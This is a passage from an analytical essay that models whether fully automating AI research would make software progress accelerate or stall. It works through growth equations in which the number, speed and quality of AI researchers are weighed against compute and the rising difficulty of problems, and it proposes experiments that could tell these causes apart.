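The analogy is weakest for checking, because testing a training method takes far more computing power than verifying a proof. If only one in a thousand combinations of known ideas is an improvement, a company that can test 100 a month and has no judgment about which to try will find one about every ten months.

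Patel's argument is therefore convincing for tasks such as speeding up training code, where tests are quick and a single number measures success, but less so for choosing a new design for a company's largest model. Taste could become more valuable as code gets easier to produce, because companies will have more ideas ready to test than their chips can handle.

### Trials that could separate the causes

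Varying one input at a time would give better evidence. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot that tried this. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model fine-tuning script run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

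Random assignment makes this better evidence than a staff survey. The result supports the view that a more capable model can speed up research engineering without adding people. But the models may differ in speed as well as ability. The task also came with a clear goal, so it didn't test whether either model could choose a worthwhile problem.

The pilot also can't separate the effect of labour from that of compute. The trial that Cunningham and colleagues proposed could, because it would vary both at random. If Greenblatt's weights are right, doubling a team's labour should make progress 1.46 times as fast, doubling its compute should make progress 1.37 times as fast, and doubling both should make progress exactly twice as fast.

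The trial would need to much more than double labour to reveal a bottleneck. With equal weights on labour and compute, doubling labour makes progress 1.41 times as fast if the elasticity of substitution is 1, and 1.33 times as fast if it is 0.5. Few experiments could detect that difference. With ten times as much labour, progress is 3.2 times as fast in the first case and 1.8 times in the second. Teams could test this fairly easily by running ten times as many AI agents for a month, although any failure to coordinate the agents would also lower the measured speed-up.

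Company records could help too. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish the share of research AI carries out, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their compute. The compute figures would directly test Tadepalli's explanation if they covered the period before AI began to help much. If compute for experiments grew no faster after October 2025 than before, extra compute can't explain the acceleration.

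A company could isolate the effect of judgment by giving every team the same coding agents and the same number of chips, and varying only whether experienced researchers or an AI choose the experiments. The trial would have to last long enough for the choices to matter, and the company would need to test any improvements in a large model, which would be expensive. But if the teams whose experiments were chosen by the AI made more progress, faster coding couldn't be the reason.

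## When speed and quality decide whether progress accelerates or stalls

A doubling of the pace at Anthropic could be a one-time jump or the start of a longer acceleration. Once AI does all the research, which one happens depends on whether AI researchers improve fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of the problems. The four views of speed and quality lead to different answers, but one equation can express them all.

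### Combining the four views

Suppose AI does all the research and the supply of chips stays fixed. Better software then gives a developer some mix of more AI researchers, faster thinking and better judgment. Let S be the software's efficiency, so that doubling S doubles effective compute. Let the number of researchers grow in proportion to S^n, their speed to S^s and their quality to S^m. If n is 0.5, for example, making the software four times as efficient doubles the number of researchers.

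If all three act through labour, and the parallel exponent λ reduces only the effect of number, the equation is:

growth rate of S = a · (q · v · N^λ)^α · C^(1−α) · S^(−β)

Replacing q, v and N with powers of S turns the first bracket into S^m · S^s · S^(λn), or S^(λn + s + m). Raising this to the power α multiplies the exponent by α. Since C is constant, the result is:

growth rate of S = constant · S^(α(λn + s + m) − β)

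Growth speeds up as S rises if the exponent is positive, so progress accelerates when:

α(λn + s + m) > β

If quality multiplies compute as well as labour, q moves outside the bracket:

growth rate of S = a · q · (v · N^λ)^α · C^(1−α) · S^(−β)

The labour share α no longer reduces the effect of quality, and the condition becomes:

α(λn + s) + m > β

Davidson and Houlden convert every improvement into extra copies, which amounts to setting n to 1 and both s and m to 0. Both conditions then reduce to Davidson and Houlden's condition, λα > β. People who value speed above number don't apply the λ penalty to s, and people who emphasise research taste expect m, which is outside the bracket, to be large.

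People who expect compute to be the limit think α shrinks as researchers become abundant. If α falls to zero, the first condition fails for any positive β. The second becomes m > β, which is the AI Futures Project's condition for acceleration through taste alone.

Models that leave out researcher quality describe what Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls a labour explosion. He considers such models something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

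### A million-fold gain

Greenblatt's guess for Redwood Research supplies values for n and s. He imagines a company that has just automated its research and runs 20,000 AIs, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. After better software has raised effective compute a million-fold, the company runs 20 million AIs at 200 times human speed. That is 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking 4 times as fast:

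n = log 1,000 / log 1,000,000 = 0.5

s = log 4 / log 1,000,000 = 0.1

With α = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, number and speed together contribute 0.5 · (0.6 · 0.5 + 0.1), or 0.20. If β is 0.25, progress stalls unless quality also improves.

The same result is easier to see in multiples. A thousand times as many copies are equivalent to a 63-fold increase in speed (1,000^0.6), and thinking 4 times as fast raises that to about 250. Because α is 0.5, research speeds up by a factor of only about 16 (√250). Over the same period the problems become 32 times as hard (1,000,000^0.25), so software improves half as fast as it did at the start.

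Quality has to make up the missing factor of 2, so it has to double over the million-fold gain if it multiplies everything. If it acts only through labour, it has to rise 4-fold, because α reduces a 4-fold improvement to a doubling. In either case, a larger improvement makes progress accelerate.

These requirements are modest for such a large gain in effective compute. Greenblatt expects ability to rise by 7.2 standard deviations over the same period, so each standard deviation would have to make a researcher only about 21 percent better if quality acts through labour, or 10 percent better if it acts on everything. The AI Futures Project's figure for research taste is about 50 percent per standard deviation, although it comes from comparing humans with each other.

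Speed has little influence here, contributing only 0.05 of the 0.20. Applying λ to speed as well would lower the total only to 0.18. To close the gap without any contribution from quality, speed would have to rise 16-fold instead of 4-fold. Whether speed is worth more than number therefore matters a lot for the initial jump, when AIs that think 30 times as fast replace people, but much less for whether progress accelerates afterwards.

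### Where the answer flips

The β of 0.25 comes from a model with different units, so the example illustrates the condition and is not a forecast. Davidson and Houlden count each doubling of effective compute as two doublings of software. If problems become 2^0.25 times as hard with each doubling of software, they become 2^0.5 times as hard with each doubling of effective compute, so the matching β is about 0.5.

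The table shows how much quality would have to rise over the million-fold gain for progress to accelerate. In each pair, the larger number applies if quality acts through labour and the smaller if it acts on everything. The values of α, n and s stay the same.

| | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| β = 0.15 | Any rise | No rise needed | No rise needed |
| β = 0.25 | 16-fold or 4-fold | 4-fold or 2-fold | Any rise |
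| β = 0.35 | 250-fold or 16-fold | 63-fold or 8-fold | 16-fold or 4-fold |
| β = 0.5 | 16,000-fold or 130-fold | 4,000-fold or 63-fold | 1,000-fold or 32-fold |

If each of Greenblatt's 7.2 standard deviations raises quality by 50%, quality rises about 18-fold. Progress then accelerates in every case in the first two rows. When β is 0.35 and λ is 0.4 or 0.6, it accelerates only if quality multiplies everything, and when β is 0.5 it doesn't accelerate in any case.

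But 18-fold may be too low. Davidson's corrected calculation from the *AI 2027* survey implied that greater ability alone makes research 2.2 times as fast for each tenfold gain in effective compute, or about 110 times as fast over a million-fold gain. This figure describes the progress of a whole company, so the threshold for acceleration at λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 is 63-fold. Progress would then accelerate slightly, with each doubling of S taking about 3 percent less time than the last. The 18-fold figure, compared with the threshold in matching units, implies that progress would slow, with each doubling taking about 6 percent longer. Both figures are rough estimates of the value of ability.

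Other values of β and α are less favourable. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) measures software as an efficiency multiplier, which is closer to effective compute. It uses a β between 0.3 and 1 and gives labour 12 to 35 percent of the weight in research. Kwa, who built the model, calls these values educated guesses.

At the most favourable end of both ranges, with Greenblatt's n and s and a λ of 0.6, quality would have to rise about 9-fold if it acts on everything and about 550-fold if it acts through labour. In the middle of both ranges, it would have to rise about 2,200-fold even if it acts on everything. Kwa's model leaves out research taste and is deliberately conservative, so his ranges don't rule out acceleration, but they make it depend much more on quality.

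### When one gain can't replace another

Adding the exponents together assumes that a large gain in quality can make up for a small gain in number. Tadepalli rejects this. His model distinguishes efficiency, which is how much research AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already do, from capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all. Progress accelerates only if both improve quickly enough:

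efficiency: λη > β

capability: λμ > (1 − σ)β

η measures how quickly efficiency rises as AI technology advances, μ measures how quickly the share of human-only tasks shrinks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks hold back progress, while improving capability alone forces the company to spread the same computing power over a growing number of tasks.

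Tadepalli expresses each condition as a rate of return that has to exceed 1. He estimates a return of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency (95 percent interval 0.45 to 2.52). Progress accelerates in 49 percent of his simulations, and efficiency has the lower return in 80 percent. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs combined.

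These conditions need not contradict the worked example, where better quality keeps a loop going that number and speed can't sustain, because "capability" in Tadepalli's model means only being able to do more kinds of task. A researcher with better judgment also gets more out of each task, which the model would count as efficiency. Tadepalli's estimate of efficiency comes from how much less compute AI needs to reach a fixed level of performance. It could therefore miss much of the gain from better judgment, and if that gain is large, 1.07 is too low.

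### One-off and continuing gains

Suppose an AI company replaces its staff with AI researchers who are 10 times better but never improve. Progress becomes 10 times as fast if quality multiplies everything, or 3.2 times as fast if it acts through labour. But because q is constant, m is zero and the condition for acceleration does not change. Working around the clock is also a one-off gain, since no later version of the AI can work more than 24 hours a day.

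A one-off gain can still matter more than whether the condition for acceleration is met. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate is that software progress becomes 8 times as fast when AI takes over research. Even without further acceleration, each year would then bring eight years' worth of software progress at the earlier pace. In their median case, r starts at 1.2 and falls as software approaches its limits. By a rough recalculation from their equations, the pace peaks no more than about a quarter above its level just after the jump, so most of the speed-up comes from the jump itself.

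Progress can be very rapid before it stalls. Suppose that software, in Davidson and Houlden's units, was doubling every three months before the 8-fold jump and that r is 0.6 afterwards. The first doubling after the jump takes about 11 days, and each one takes 15 percent longer than the last. The pace returns to its old level after 15 doublings, which take about a year and a half. At the old pace, software would have doubled only six times in that period.

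The condition matters much more over a longer period or with a higher r. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from three subfields of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed at these levels after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would reach ten times today's within about a year and a half. This calculation leaves out the fall in r that keeps the acceleration so small in Davidson and Houlden's median case.

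One-off gains can also look like acceleration when they arrive in sequence. If AI takes over coding this year, data analysis next year and the choice of experiments the year after, progress speeds up in each of the three years even if the completed loop would stall. The faster pace at Anthropic could be part of such a sequence. Companies could test this by comparing successive AI models on the same chips, recording how many copies they can run, how fast each copy thinks, and how much more progress it makes with the same experiments. A gain that keeps recurring from one model to the next would be evidence that n, s or m is positive.

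### Choosing between copies, speed and quality

The three exponents aren't independent, because a developer has to divide the same improvement in software among all three gains. For example, a more capable model may cost more to run, so the developer can run fewer copies. Greenblatt describes his mix only as one plausible choice.

A company could instead put everything into running more copies. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a 4-fold gain in training efficiency cuts the cost of running an AI of the same ability by a factor of 2 to 4, which puts n between 0.5 and 1. In the example with a β of 0.25, copies alone contribute 0.30 if n is 1, which is enough for progress to accelerate, but only 0.15 if n is 0.5, and progress stalls.

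Greenblatt's mix contributes 0.20 before counting quality. If the alternative really is an n of 1, his mix is better only if quality rises more than 4-fold when it acts on everything, or more than 16-fold when it acts through labour. An 18-fold rise would exceed both thresholds, though it would only narrowly exceed the second.

No developer could achieve the best figure for all three exponents at once, and combining them would count the same gain more than once. An n of 1 from the all-copies case, Greenblatt's s of 0.1 and an m of 0.21 from the 18-fold rise in quality would give a total of 0.56, which exceeds even a β of 0.5.

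The trade-off isn't one for one, though. Some discoveries make a model cheaper or faster without offering any way to make it smarter, so a company that cared only about ability would waste them. Greenblatt guesses that focusing entirely on ability would raise the ability gained per tenfold increase in effective compute from 1.2 standard deviations to only 1.3 or 1.4.

He also gives two reasons to want more copies. Some work is easy to divide and benefits little from greater intelligence, and a company trying to fit many generations of AI into a year needs shorter training runs, which favour smaller and faster models.

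The best mix could change as research progresses. If compute becomes the tighter limit, extra copies and faster thinking lose value, and a company would do better to invest in quality, provided that quality multiplies everything. The company could also move towards research that needs fewer experiments. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) leaves this option out of its equations but lists it as a reason to expect faster progress. Treating n, s, m and α as constants over a million-fold gain is therefore a considerable simplification.

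### Where acceleration ends

If the exponent in the combined equation stayed positive forever, software would become infinitely good by some finite date. Ord argues that this is harder to achieve than the equations suggest, because they leave out the generation time, which is how long an AI takes to produce a successor that can start work itself. If every generation takes three months, only four fit into a year, so software can't become infinitely good however large each improvement is.

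Progress can still be faster than exponential. Suppose software starts at a level of 2 and each three-month generation squares it, giving 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 by the end of the year. Each generation multiplies the level by more than the last one did, but the level is finite on every date. Ord thinks growth models overlook this possibility because they usually assume the rate of progress depends on a power of S. He expects a period of faster-than-exponential progress to end when the generation time can't shrink further.

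Speed may therefore matter in a way that s doesn't capture. Extra copies can make each improvement larger, but faster thinking also shortens the time needed to design the next system. Neither directly shortens training runs, which Chan and colleagues note can take three months or more. A developer could avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving a model it has already trained, though it is unclear how much improvement this would allow.

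Software improvements also have limits, since no algorithm running on a pocket calculator could match a top scientist. To estimate the room for improvement, Davidson and Houlden start with a human's lifetime of learning, which they put at about 10^24 calculations. They suppose that training the first AI able to automate all of AI research takes about 10^28, so matching the efficiency of human learning would be a 10,000-fold improvement, give or take a factor of 100.

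Human learning is probably also far from the limit. The brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but takes in only about a billion data points in 30 years, far fewer than a developer would use to train an AI model of that size. Davidson and Houlden guess, very roughly, that such inefficiencies leave room for another 4 to 10 tenfold improvements beyond the human level, for a total of 6 to 16. For comparison, the largest historical gain they found was a 100-fold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training GPT-2, an early language model.

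At the bottom of that range, the million-fold gain in the worked example would use up all the room for improvement. The values of n, s and m would fall towards zero along the way, and a loop that began by accelerating would slow down well before reaching the limit. The AI Futures Project's model also ends with AI approaching the limits of intelligence, and in some of its simulations progress stalls before superintelligence unless the company gets more chips.

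In Davidson and Houlden's model, a higher initial r makes acceleration steeper and longer-lasting. Because r falls steadily to zero, a loop that starts with an r of 1.2 stops accelerating after a sixth of the doublings between it and the limit, while one that starts at 3.6 keeps accelerating for nearly three quarters of them. They acknowledge that returns could worsen much earlier, or stay high until software is within a factor of ten of its limit.
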